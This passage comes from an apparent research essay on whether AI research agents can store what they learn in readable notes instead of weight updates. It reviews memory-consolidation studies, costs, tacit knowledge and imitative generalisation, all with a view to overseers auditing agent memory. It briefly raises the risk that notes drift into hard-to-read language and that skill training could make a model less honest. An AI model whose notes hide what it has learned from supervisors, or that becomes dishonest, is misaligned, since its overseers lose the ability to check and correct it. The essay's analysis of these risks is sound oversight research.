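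The choice of problems also matters, because all five are mathematical constructions, on which training had improved the scores only slightly. They don't include the GPU kernel, which took 71% longer to run when the weights were frozen. Together, the results are good evidence that a frozen model with well-organised notes can keep up with this kind of training on this kind of problem, but much weaker evidence that notes are better.

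### Training a small model to direct a frozen one

TTT-Discover trains the model that writes the programs. Three other groups in 2026 split the work between two models. They train one during the search to decide what to try, and a frozen one carries it out. All three compared this with a version without training and mostly found that training helped.

*PACEvolve++* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains an advisor model with four or eight billion weights to suggest ideas, check whether they are new and select one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger Google model, then writes the code. The trained and untrained systems both keep a written record of ideas and the experiments that tested them, so the comparison is between text memory alone and text memory plus weight updates. The tasks are closer to an automated researcher's work than the mathematical tasks are. In two of them, recommending videos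 and predicting the effects of protein mutations, scoring a candidate means training a model, with a time limit of 20 minutes.

The search found better solutions on both of those tasks with the trained advisor. On the third task, spreading a large AI model's work evenly over many chips, the two versions found equally good solutions, but the trained one used half as many attempts. Measured in experiments, text alone therefore carries a compute tax of about 100%, not counting the compute used for training. Yan and colleagues write that they couldn't afford to repeat their experiments, so nobody knows how much the factor of two would vary between runs.

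Liu and colleagues also tried other training methods on the same advisor. The method from TTT-Discover did badly with groups of eight attempts instead of 512. On the video task with the smaller advisor, it scored 0.073 on a standard measure of ranking quality, against 0.102 for their own method. They may therefore have beaten a form of weight updating that isn't the strongest for this kind of work. A laboratory that could run only a few expensive experiments at a time would probably use a different method.

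*Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Guidance-TTT. A small model, Qwen3-8B, reads summaries of an earlier solution and proposes a change in plain language, and a frozen larger model, GLM-5.2, rewrites the program to make that change. On a task of packing irregular shapes into a rectangle, the system scored 91.89 when the small model was trained and 84.85 when it was frozen. On the GPU kernel, the times were 1,226 microseconds with training and 1,257 without.

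The packing result favours weight updates by a wide margin, though again with one search per setting. A larger, 14-billion-weight guidance model scored 89.80, so changes that ought to help can lower the score by a couple of points. The difference in the kernel result is too small to favour either method. Jiang and colleagues timed the kernel from the 8-billion-weight run at 1,226 microseconds in one evaluation and 1,297 in another, a gap twice the gain from training. Showing the small model a summary of a second earlier solution cut the time to 1,167 microseconds, but it also lowered the packing score to 82.12.

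The paper also reports a lower cost when the large model is kept frozen. With gpt-oss-120b writing the programs, training only the small model cost about $120 and reached 83.19 on the packing task. Training gpt-oss-120b itself, as TTT-Discover does, cost about $283 and reached 83.72. Part of the saving comes from making 3,840 attempts instead of 25,600.

Jiang and colleagues describe a weakness of training that written notes might avoid. The reward is a single number for the finished program, so it doesn't show whether the idea was bad or the other model implemented a good idea badly. In one round of the packing search, two proposals described the same mechanism. One program failed to compile and scored zero, which pushed the small model away from the idea. The other ran and scored 91.32. Guideline memory in TTME receives the error messages, so a note could record the failure as a coding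 error rather than a flaw in the idea.

*HARNESSTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the question of where a lesson should be kept. In its system, a trained model called the proposer writes a "harness" for a frozen model with nine billion weights. A harness consists of the instructions, reusable procedures, small tools and settings that control how a model works on a task, all of which people can read.

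On two problems, they compared three ways of using 320 attempts, counting both proposals and searches: training the model that solves the problem, having a frozen proposer improve the harness through text, and training the proposer. On a scale where 1 is the best result, the trained proposer had reached 1.00 on the Erdős problem and 0.90 on AC2 after 128 attempts, while the frozen proposer had reached 0.34 and 0.41. Training the problem-solving model came last, with 0.26 on AC2 and a result too low to plot on the Erdős problem. So text edits from a frozen proposer beat the kind of training that TTT-Discover does, in agreement with Liu and colleagues, but did worse than training the proposer.

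On a wider set of 13 tasks, the trained proposer beat the text-only version on 11, tied on one and lost narrowly on one. Each result comes from a single search, and the text-only version may also have been a weak baseline. The table lists its scores beside those of TTME with models of eight billion weights.

| Problem | HarnessTTT, text only | HarnessTTT, trained proposer | TTME |
|---|---|---|---|
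| Erdős (lower) | 0.395849 | 0.380919 | 0.380927 |
| AC1 (lower) | 1.509800 | 1.504680 | 1.504329 |
| AC2 (higher) | 0.926300 | 0.933900 | 0.949248 |
| Determinant (higher) | 0.517212 | 0.921053 | 0.579938 |

The models, starting programs and numbers of attempts all differ, and Ma and colleagues attribute part of the AC2 gap to the better starting program of the earlier systems. Still, TTME's notes do far better than the text-only harness on the first three problems and about as well as the trained proposer on two of them. On the determinant problem the result is reversed, by a margin much larger than any in Liu and colleagues' results. That score is unstable, though, because the same method reached only 0.807 with a model three times larger.

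These three systems seem to contradict Liu and colleagues' finding that adding training to notes gave worse results than notes alone. The results may differ because the systems trained different models. Liu and colleagues trained the one model that wrote both the programs and the notes, so any damage from training would affect both. The other three trained a separate model that proposes ideas and didn't change the model that carries them out.

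If that is right, the strongest rival to an agent that only keeps notes is one that also trains a small model to use them. The legibility tax on these tasks would then range from no extra experiments on the easier problems to a doubling of the number of experiments. The strict version of the readable-memory requirement would forbid the rival agent, even though its ideas and harnesses are all in plain text, because what the small model has learned about which idea to propose next is stored in its weights. The interval version would also forbid it in practice, because the updates help only if they happen during the search.

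One advantage of text is that, unlike weight updates, it can be moved to a different model. Ma and colleagues took the harnesses their system had developed with the nine-billion-weight model and gave them to five other models without any retraining. The average score over 11 tasks rose for all five, by 1.2 to 13.4 points, in a single search for each. A laboratory that replaces its models every few months would lose whatever its agents had learned through weight updates, unless it trained each new model on the same experience.

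### One problem at a time

Every one of these experiments had an automatic scorer, and most gave scores that could rise in small steps. Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that their method works only with such continuous rewards, and they leave problems with yes-or-no outcomes, or with answers that no program can check, to future work. TTME also depends on a score, since an idea enters its strategy memory only if the new program scored higher than the old one. A researcher deciding whether to believe a surprising result has no such score, and may not find out for months whether the decision was right.

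The systems also carried nothing they learned on one problem over to another. TTT-Discover trains a model to solve one problem and does not use it afterwards, and TTME begins each run with empty stores. These results therefore measure the legibility tax on something narrower than research judgment.

Testing on short searches of a single problem probably favours notes over weight updates. Such a search can manage with 24 guidelines and a modest number of strategies, all of them relevant. After a year of varied projects, an agent would have far more lessons than fit in its context window, and would have to find the right ones and keep them all accurate. Weight updates could also draw on a year of experience instead of 25,600 attempts at one question.

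## What happens to written memory as experience accumulates?

As its text memory grows, an automated researcher has more trouble finding the relevant entry, and its developer pays for the model to read more text on every call. The agent's recorded lessons can also become less accurate each time it condenses and rewrites them. The rewriting matters most for the readable-memory requirement, because in some experiments it made agents perform worse than they did with no memory.

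### Finding the right entry

A single note can give an agent information it cannot get any other way. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a code repository with two interchangeable login modules, where only a team decision determined which one to use. Without access to that decision, new sessions guessed and made the same mistake every time. When an earlier session had recorded the decision, neither a small model nor a frontier model made the mistake.

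In that test, the agent only had to answer a direct question about which module to use. In research, the agent usually has to notice for itself that a stored lesson applies. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models are much worse at this than at recalling a fact on request, and get even worse as the context grows. An agent that sees an early gain in a small run would have to recall the forty-run note without a prompt.

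*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly such a store grows. The agent made 100 attempts at each of ten machine-learning competitions and 50 at each of 50 GPU-kernel problems. It began every task with an empty library, wrote lessons as it went, and chose which ones to reread before each attempt. On the competitions, with gpt-oss-120b as the model, it ended with 312 lessons, roughly three per attempt.

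A library of written lessons raised scores by an average of only 2.1% over an agent with no lessons. Deleting any lesson that the model had ignored for five attempts in a row added another 4.1% and reduced the library from 312 lessons to 31. The strongest model, gpt-6-sol, reread only about one lesson every two attempts, whereas gpt-oss-120b reread six or seven per attempt.

Stronger models may have less to gain from their notes. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, found that the same stored experience that helped mid-level agents lowered the scores of the strongest ones by several points, although most of its conditions were run only once. In *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026), a small model solved 47 of 98 coding tasks with an automatic reminder of its earlier findings and 48 without one. About a fifth of the tasks came out differently when the model tried them again,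 which is enough variation to hide or mimic an effect of memory in a small test that runs each task once.

### What rewriting does to a lesson

A memory that grows by three lessons per attempt seems to need consolidation. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested what happens when an agent consolidates its memory repeatedly. They used five existing benchmarks, which cover household chores and science experiments in text simulations, online shopping, and tasks in apps and on websites. They also built a stream of puzzles modelled on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows coloured grids before and after a hidden change, and the model must write a program that makes the same change. The agent turns solved puzzles into written lessons and revises the lessons it already has.

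On ScienceWorld, the science benchmark, scores rose for about 20 updates and then declined, sometimes below the score without memory. On the shopping benchmark, one method succeeded 64% of the time with lessons from 8 examples. With lessons from 128, it succeeded 20% of the time, the same as without memory.

Zhang and colleagues' main result comes from 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved with no memory. They passed these puzzles through the loop one at a time, with the correct solution each time, for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of them. Their abstract states that it "fails on 54%" of the puzzles, but their data show accuracy falling to about 54%, so it failed on about 46%.

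Even 46% overstates the damage, because some of the 19 original successes were lucky. The researchers repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set, the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. It solved an average of 58.5% of them with no memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten. If it had reliably solved the original 19, the average without memory would have been at least 79%. The agent still lost 20 points, about four times the usual variation between runs, after seeing only correct solutions to the same puzzles.

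To find out which part of the process caused the harm, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a stream of 400 puzzles with solutions and restricted how it could change its memory after each one. They then tested it on 50 new puzzles from the same families.

| What the agent does with each solved puzzle | Accuracy on new puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| Keeps nothing | 38.6 |
| Writes lessons and rewrites old ones | 43.2 |
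| Adds lessons, sees old ones but can't change them | 50.0 |
| Adds and deletes lessons, never edits them | 64.0 |
| Adds lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keeps the solved puzzle and its program as they are | 76.6 |

The first two figures and the last are averages over ten runs. The others were not repeated, and one puzzle accounts for two points. Still, the order is informative. Rewriting in place did the most harm, and deleting whole entries helped. Merely seeing the old lessons also seems to have hurt, perhaps because mistakes in them influenced the new ones. But even the best distilled lessons lost something that the raw records kept.

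*Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, Zhang's web page about the same work, gives an example of lost detail. GPT-5-mini was learning to recolour the largest object in a grid, and its first lesson mentioned maximum size. After fifty rounds, the lesson was to find the maximum of "a derived per-object numeric attribute", with no mention of size. The forty-run note could lose detail in the same way and become "early gains are unreliable", and a later agent would apply it to models of any size.

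Raw records also did well outside the puzzles. On the household benchmark, over four repeats, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 52% of the time without memory and 91% with a log of earlier episodes. With lessons from three published distillation methods, it reached 75%, 69% and 57%. The agent also doesn't need to keep every record. On the puzzle stream, an agent that could only keep or delete raw records matched or beat one that could also write lessons from them. Zhang claims more broadly that selectively kept records match or beat every distillation method tested. That is nearly right, but on the app benchmark, distilled lessons beat the best result from logs for two models, by 76% to 73% and 74% to 70%.

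Better models may still have this problem. Zhang and colleagues ran four of them in OpenCode, a general-purpose coding agent that could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory.

| Model | No memory (%) | Best score along the way (%) | After 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

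The middle column shows the best of several checkpoints, chosen after the fact, so it overstates the peaks, and GPT-5.5's peak is only one puzzle above its starting point. Claude Sonnet 5 finished eight points above its score without memory, so the decline doesn't always cancel the benefit. The other three models finished no higher than their scores without memory, and two of them finished lower.

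The length of the memory doesn't seem to cause the drop in accuracy. When the researchers padded the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), accuracy fell by less than four points. Updating the memory less often helped. Accuracy after 400 puzzles was 59.0% when lessons were written after every 32 puzzles, compared with 43.2% when they were written after every puzzle. A laboratory could have its agents consolidate their memory once a month and keep the raw records, but the memory would be much longer.

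### Accurate records take longer to read

If the most accurate memory is the one that keeps the most text, overseers have more to read. In one test, an agent that added lessons without seeing its old ones built up 3.8 times as much text as an agent that could see them, because it couldn't tell what it had already written, and it eventually overran its context window. A person reading 250 words a minute could read a 20,000-token memory (about 15,000 words) in an hour, but would need nearly four hours for one 3.8 times as long.

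The agent cannot keep everything in view forever either. Inhar (2026) argues in *Agentic Memory Should Localize Compression* that long-running agents must compress their memory, and recommends dividing it into modules so that changing one affects only the tasks that use it.

Tam and colleagues tested a compromise called folding. The agent writes a short digest of every attempt, never merges the digests, and can reopen the full record of any attempt. With a limit of 32,000 tokens of context, folding kept an average of 42 past attempts in view and used about 12,100 tokens. The baseline, which kept only the latest attempts in full, kept about six in view and used about 18,400. Folding improved scores by an average of 8.6% over that baseline and scored highest with all three models on both sets of tasks. A running summary, the approach Claude Code takes in long sessions, used as many tokens as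 folding and improved scores by 0.3%. With folding, a supervisor could also skim the digests and open the records behind any that looked doubtful.

A smaller memory can also be more accurate, provided the agent deletes whole entries and doesn't blend them. Deletion beat merging in Tam and colleagues' experiments and beat rewriting on the puzzles. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for small frozen models running on devices such as robots. Their software removes the entries with the least expected value per byte. It reached 97% of the accuracy of an agent with the full memory while using 37% of the space, and it corrected some errors that stale entries had caused. The paper also cites other researchers' finding that raw records hurt performance on hard cases while lessons distilled from the same records helped slightly, the opposite of what happened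 on the puzzles.

Deleting entries can hinder oversight, because a supervisor may want to see an entry that the agent finds useless. A version history would solve this with little extra effort. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that coding agents already work on files under version control, which stores every earlier version, but that their memory systems don't use it to undo changes.

The longest record of such a memory in use is *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026), which describes eight months of one coding agent working on one codebase, now about 633,000 lines long. The agent's memory grew to 389 curated files and an index of 19,065 passages. The agent proposed 154 decisions and 186 dead ends for a permanent record, and the human operator confirmed 59 of the decisions and 47 of the dead ends, rejecting about two-thirds of the total. The project had no comparison without memory,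 so it can't show how much the notes helped, but reviewing them was a regular job for the operator.

### Frozen agents that improve on the job

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides the best evidence that written memory can keep improving a frozen model's performance. Tablan and colleagues tested their company's memory product on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. Agents had to work out the bank's rules from about 700 policy documents, and a program checked whether they had left the customer's account in the right state. Each agent attempted every task four times and wrote to its memory only after a conversation ended.

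In one version, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after a failure. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% with memory and only success-or-failure feedback, and 17.0% with memory and corrections. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8% without memory to 39.7% with corrections. With memory, Mistral Large also solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without it.

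Memory had decayed on the puzzles after 400 steps. Each condition here had a similar number of conversations, 388, yet success was highest on the last of the four attempts. This may be because the agent added to its memory much more than it rewrote it. After each conversation it wrote one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", and it could not weaken a rule that a correction had confirmed. Even so, lessons didn't always last. After solving a task with corrections, Mistral Large solved it again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 83% of the time.

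The study is a weak guide to research judgment for two reasons. The agent attempted the same 97 tasks repeatedly, whereas an automated researcher rarely repeats an experiment whose answer it already has. Lessons from one task also did not visibly help with others. On first attempts, agents with memory did about as well as those without, even late in the round, when the store already held lessons from most other tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on its own rule. Each condition was run only once, and all three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

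Each model could use notes written by the other. Mistral Large reached 28.9% with Claude Sonnet 5's notes, better than with its own. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral Large's notes.

### Carrying lessons from one research task to the next

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to an automated researcher's work. Five agents worked through series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind some data, with 30 minutes for each task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files, code and results from task to task, and another started afresh every time. The models stayed frozen and everything the first copy carried over was readable, so that copy would comply with the strict version of the rule.

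The search score is higher when an agent finds good solutions sooner. Both columns of the table show the advantage of the copy that kept its experience, on a 100-point scale.

| Agent | Search score | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience made all five agents faster on average, mostly because they reached a first working solution sooner. It improved the best solution found by an average of 24 points a quarter of the way through the time allowed, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better results. The gains for the last two agents may be noise. Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison only for GPT-5.6-Sol, whose search gain varied by up to 7.1 points between repeats, more than the gain itself.

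They also tested written lessons by themselves. Each task in a series on energy systems began in a new session, with only a set of "insight cards" carried over from earlier tasks. A card stated a claim, the evidence for it, the agent's confidence, where it applied and when it might fail, much like the forty-run note. Compared with cards from an unrelated series, these cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed the rest of their search. They gave the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a worse first solution but sped up the rest of its search. Relevant cards did not reliably improve the final result for any agent. In one case, a very specific card kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with a weaker type of model.

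Reaching the same result sooner is still useful to a laboratory, because it shortens the delay that the readable-memory requirement might cause. But series of five half-hour tasks are far from a year of research, and the advantage shrank when GPT-5.6-Sol had an hour for each task. Neither this study nor the banking study included an agent that learned the same lessons through weight updates. They therefore measure what notes add to a frozen model, and the legibility tax could be large or small relative to that gain.

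### The price of reading notes on every call

An agent that loads its notes into the context window pays to read them each time it calls the model. Suppose the notes take up 20,000 tokens and the model costs $2 per million tokens of input, a price chosen for illustration. The notes then add $0.04 to every call. A weight update costs more at the start, but adds nothing to the length of the prompt. If the update costs $500, about what Yuksekgonul and colleagues estimated for one run of TTT-Discover, the notes become the more expensive choice after

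$$N = \frac{500}{20{,}000 \times 2/1{,}000{,}000} = 12{,}500 \text{ calls.}$$

Providers often cache text that the model has recently processed and charge less for rereading it. If cached reading costs a tenth as much, the figure rises from 12,500 calls to 125,000. An agent that called the model every 30 seconds, day and night, would make 12,500 calls in a little over four days and 125,000 in about six weeks. A memory 3.8 times as long would reduce these figures to about 3,300 and 33,000 calls. Caching works only while the text stays the same, so an agent that often edits its notes would save less.

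The calculation leaves out the model calls needed to write and condense notes. These may take little computation compared with training. TTME used less than a fifth of the computation of weight updates, even with those calls included. But the calculation also leaves out three larger disadvantages of weight updates.

The $500 training run covers only lessons learned up to one date, whereas notes stay current. If the developer retrained every week, notes would be cheaper unless the agent made more than 12,500 calls a week, or one every 48 seconds. With caching, the break-even point would be one call every five seconds.

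Serving agents also costs more when each one stores what it learns in its own weights. A provider can process requests from many agents together when they all use the same weights, but a thousand agents with different weights would need a thousand different models. Training only a small set of extra weights, as TTT-Discover does, reduces this cost because the agents can share the rest of the model.

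The third is evaluation. Tablan and colleagues report that few organisations retrain the agents they use, partly because every update requires new performance and safety tests. These tests are useful because training can damage a model. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes work in which training a model on a series of new tasks eroded its general ability, its obedience to instructions and its safety training, although some of the lost ability was recoverable. If testing an update cost $1,500, the whole update would cost $2,000, and the notes would stay cheaper for the first 50,000 calls, or 500,000 with caching.

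A developer can't claim all of that saving, though, because changes to the notes need testing too. The puzzle experiments show that new notes can make a frozen model fail at things it could do before. Testing notes should take less work, because a supervisor can see exactly which lines changed and can undo them without a training run. But a laboratory that let its agents edit their notes every hour could not run a full set of tests after each edit.

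## Can research judgment be written down at all?

An agent can damage a lesson by rewriting it, but some lessons may never reach its notes. Experienced researchers often can't explain why a result looks wrong to them, or why one experiment seems worth a month and another doesn't. If most research judgment is like this, agents required to keep their memory readable would retain the part that is easy to state and lose the more valuable part.

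### What the laser builders could not read

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called such knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that people can recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. He also noted that police helped witnesses convey faces they couldn't put into words by having them pick out the matching noses, mouths and other features from a large collection of pictures.

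In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found tacit knowledge in physics when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. He published the results in 1974 as *The TEA Set*. No laboratory had built a working laser from published articles alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working one, and even contact did not guarantee success. Collins later attributed part of this to details that nobody knew were important. For example, one electrical lead had to be short, and builders who closely copied a working machine got this right before they understood why.

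Anyone can write down the length of a lead once they know it matters. An automated researcher can recover such details more easily than Collins's physicists could, because it works through code and commands, and its logs record what it did whether or not it noticed. In the forty-run example, the logs contained the learning-rate changes that the agent's note left out.

A physicist who builds lasers for a year becomes more skilled at it even if she writes nothing down. A frozen model that runs experiments for a year has the same weights at the end, so it has learned only what it put into text. Under the strict version of the rule, the agent would lack, rather than hide, any judgment that its notes can't express, except what its original training supplied.

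### Lessons in combination

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) make this argument about present-day agents in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. They compare an agent with stored notes to a person who writes her lessons in a diary and benefits only if she opens it in the right situation. They accept that notes improve performance and that a frozen model can reason well about what it reads. But they point out that the model is no more competent than before when the notes are missing, and they try to prove that for some skills a frozen model needs far more examples than a trained one.

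The skills in question involve combining things. Suppose an agent has to predict what happens when someone makes two changes to a training recipe at once. With k possible changes, there are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The agent has records of n pairs and can look up the answer for those. For any other pair, the frozen model has to work out the answer from similar cases, and it is right at most a fraction ᾱ of the time. Its overall accuracy is then at most

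$$\frac{n}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\bar{\alpha}$$

and to reach a target accuracy of 1 − δ it needs at least this many records:

$$n_R \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}}\,N$$

A model trained on the records may need fewer of them, because it can learn the rule that governs all the pairs. The number it needs depends on the complexity of that rule, d, and not on the number of pairs, and is at most a constant times (d log(1/δ) + log(1/β))/δ, where β is the chance of failure the developer accepts.

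The table shows this for a 90% target, with β at 5% and d equal to the number of possible changes. The last column leaves out the constant, which the theorem doesn't specify.

| Possible changes | Pairs | Frozen model's accuracy on new pairs | Records the frozen model needs | Examples for training, before the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 60% | 3,700 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 85% | 1,650 | 2,300 |
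| 100 | 4,950 | 90% | no minimum | 2,300 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 60% | 375,000 | 23,000 |

With a thousand possible changes, the frozen model is at a large disadvantage. With a hundred, a constant of two would reverse the order in the top row, so the theorem doesn't show which agent learns faster. The comparison also depends on ᾱ. Xu and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't apply once the frozen model reaches the target on new pairs by itself. They expect ᾱ to be low when the rule was rare or absent in the model's original training, as with a company's legal conventions. AI research as a whole is well represented in that training, but a laboratory's newest unpublished results are not.

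The agent can also raise ᾱ by writing better notes. The theorem bounds how well a frozen model does when it reads stored examples, but an agent that worked out the rule for combining changes and wrote it down might predict new pairs much better. Xu and colleagues accept this too, so their remaining objection is that the agent loses the skill whenever it fails to load the note.

Xu and colleagues cite experiments that point in different directions. In one, agents trained on their own reflections beat agents that kept theirs in an external store, and by a wider margin on unfamiliar types of question. In another, training and examples in the prompt generalised about equally well when the model and data were the same. They admit that they have no test on a frontier model with equal compute. They say their view would be refuted in a given field if a frozen system consistently matched an updating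 one on new combinations, given the same experience and resources. The results of TTME, the note-keeping search, don't meet that condition, because each run was scored on the problem it had learned from.

### Could notes open a new field?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger claim about what he calls open-ended continual learning, in which an AI invents new fields, and then further fields that build on them, with no human input. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post on agents that keep learning after release, quotes his view that large language models can't do this at all. If he is wrong, he thinks they would need continual weight updates, because an AI could not work with centuries of new ideas held only in its context window.

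Byrnes defends the claim with a thought experiment in the comments on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. A language model is trained on data that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Understanding one concept in linear algebra requires understanding others, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices.

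A human student gets through this because her brain changes as she reads, and after some weeks the sentence makes sense. The model processes its whole context with the same weights each time it produces a token. Byrnes argues that its fixed number of layers, the successive stages of computation, is too small to build up the concepts. He thinks writing notes doesn't help because they are more text that the model has to understand from scratch. In his view, even the working notes of the mathematicians who invented the matrix would make no difference.

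One commenter replied that writing lets a model get around the limit on layers. When a model writes down a conclusion, the result of its last layer becomes input to its first, and a good explanation could let it grasp in a few layers what took many to work out. Training could also teach the model to write explanations suited to itself, and to try a different one when the first doesn't help. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations. Nobody has run the experiment, as he acknowledges. He also cites a general impression among mathematicians that language models, despite their achievements, haven't come up with useful new conceptual frames, but newer models could overturn that.

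Byrnes's main view is that no language model can open new fields by itself, with or without weight updates. If he is right, requiring readable memory would not hold back that kind of work until someone built a different sort of AI. His fallback view is that weight updates would let language models open new fields, which implies a very high legibility tax on a rare kind of research.

However, automated AI research may not need it. The same commenter argued that statistics, machine learning and performance engineering already have well-developed concepts, and that plenty of AI research requires little beyond them. Similarly, the post that quotes Byrnes suggests that readable updates may be enough for most learning on the job, while the hardest problems, such as those in mathematics or cancer research, could still require changes to the weights.

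### Searching for a text instead of weights

So far the agent has written its notes by summarising its experience. Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious method, called "learning the prior", in which a developer would search for the text that best explains the data, much as training searches for the best weights. Beth Barnes explains a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*.

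Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. A neural network trained on them may learn that a husky is a picture with white pixels in its lower half, and then fail on huskies standing on grass. Barnes's method instead looks for a text z, a set of labelling instructions, with the highest value of

$$\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P_H(y \mid x, z)$$

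P_H(z) is how plausible people find the text z. P_H(y | x, z) is how likely they think label y is for photo x if the text is true. Since people can't judge every candidate text, the developer trains models to predict their judgments.

"A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a photo with white pixels at the bottom" explain the labelled photos equally well, so the sum is the same for both. Their scores differ only in the first term, the log of how plausible people find each description. If people find the wolf description a hundred times more plausible, its score is higher by log 100, or about 4.6. To make up that difference over twenty photos, the white-pixel description would have to make each correct label about 26% more likely than the wolf description does.

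The forty runs leave the same kind of choice, between the rules "distrust early gains" and "distrust changes to the learning rate". Under Barnes's scheme, people would decide by judging which rule is more plausible, and the chosen rule would be a sentence they could read.

Barnes calls the scheme more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and most of her doubts concern whether it is practical. When training a network, we can compute which direction to move each weight, but we have no similar way to compute how to improve a text, so the search for the best one could be very hard. That text might also be far too long to read without help from other AI systems. Christiano himself thought that finding the text looked harder than training a network directly, though the scheme would have to nearly match direct training to be competitive.

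Her biggest worry, which Polanyi also raised, is that language may not be able to convey some kinds of knowledge at any reasonable length. In her example, a blind person labelling the dogs from text alone would need instructions for calculating edges and shapes pixel by pixel. She sees even less hope of explaining in words how proteins fold, because people don't understand that as well as they understand vision.

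She therefore suggests a mixed medium, a neural network whose parts carry written labels such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A person could then rely on the network for what is hard to describe and check that the parts fit together sensibly. She notes that a team at OpenAI learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart by studying pictures of what individual neurons respond to. Like the police collection of noses and mouths, the pictures conveyed something that is hard to put into words. But most of such a network's knowledge would still be in its weights, so the readable-memory requirement as defined here would exclude it.

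### Notes for most work, weights for the rest

In *Prosaic Continual Learning*, HunterJay says he thinks the dispute matters less than it seems, because long context windows, short memories and detailed documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. He distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent. Text supplies the information, and developers already release a more intelligent model every few months.

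He illustrates this with invented numbers. A model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for its current task, leaving 500,000 for memories. If it does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens, the space lasts 50 days. By then a better model arrives, inherits the notes and compresses them. HunterJay thinks 1,000 tokens per task is pessimistic, since most entries could point to longer documents on disk.

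The compression step is a weak point, because after repeatedly consolidating its lessons, GPT-5.4 lost accuracy on puzzles it had already solved. Cost is another, since a full memory of 500,000 tokens would add $1 to every call, or ten cents with caching, at an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens.

Commenters on the post objected that notes can't capture some skills. One pointed out that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context but not how to play like the best humans. HunterJay replied that Claude can already play a newly invented game, somewhat badly, after reading the rules and some examples, and that it would improve if it recorded its mistakes and the reasons for them. Both may be right, because notes can make a poor player competent without giving it the skill that years of practice would.

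He also proposes training models to write better notes. After finishing a task, the model would write its memories. The developer would then score it on how well a fresh copy does on later tasks with those memories, minus a penalty for length. This training could reduce the legibility tax, but HunterJay warns that it may push the notes toward dense, hard-to-read language. A laboratory could then comply with the requirement but lose much of the audit value.

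Other researchers would store what a model learns both in its weights and outside them. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, write that learning in context is quick and takes little compute but typically can't match the gains from weight updates on its own, and they see no good reason to restrict a model to either. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, propose an external memory that takes in new experience immediately, with occasional weight updates that distil the accumulated memories into the model. Xu and colleagues recommend much the same, but would put each update into a separate set of added weights that the developer can switch off. They would allow an update only after checks on security and on what the model has forgotten. These designs resemble the interval version of the rule more than the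 strict one.

A developer could also divide lessons by subject. Beliefs about results, reasons for choosing a direction and anything about the agent's own goals would stay in text, because supervisors most need to read those, and training would handle skills such as writing fast code. But training on a skill may teach more than the skill. The post that quotes Byrnes compares this to how people paid by the billable hour can become less honest about how they spend their time.

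### Tests of research judgment

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tests one part of research judgment directly, by giving a model a research goal and two ideas and having it predict which idea will do better on a benchmark. Qwen3-8B, the small open model used in several of the discovery experiments, scored 20.13% before training and 77.1% after training on pairs of ideas with known outcomes. The trained model outperformed much larger frontier models.

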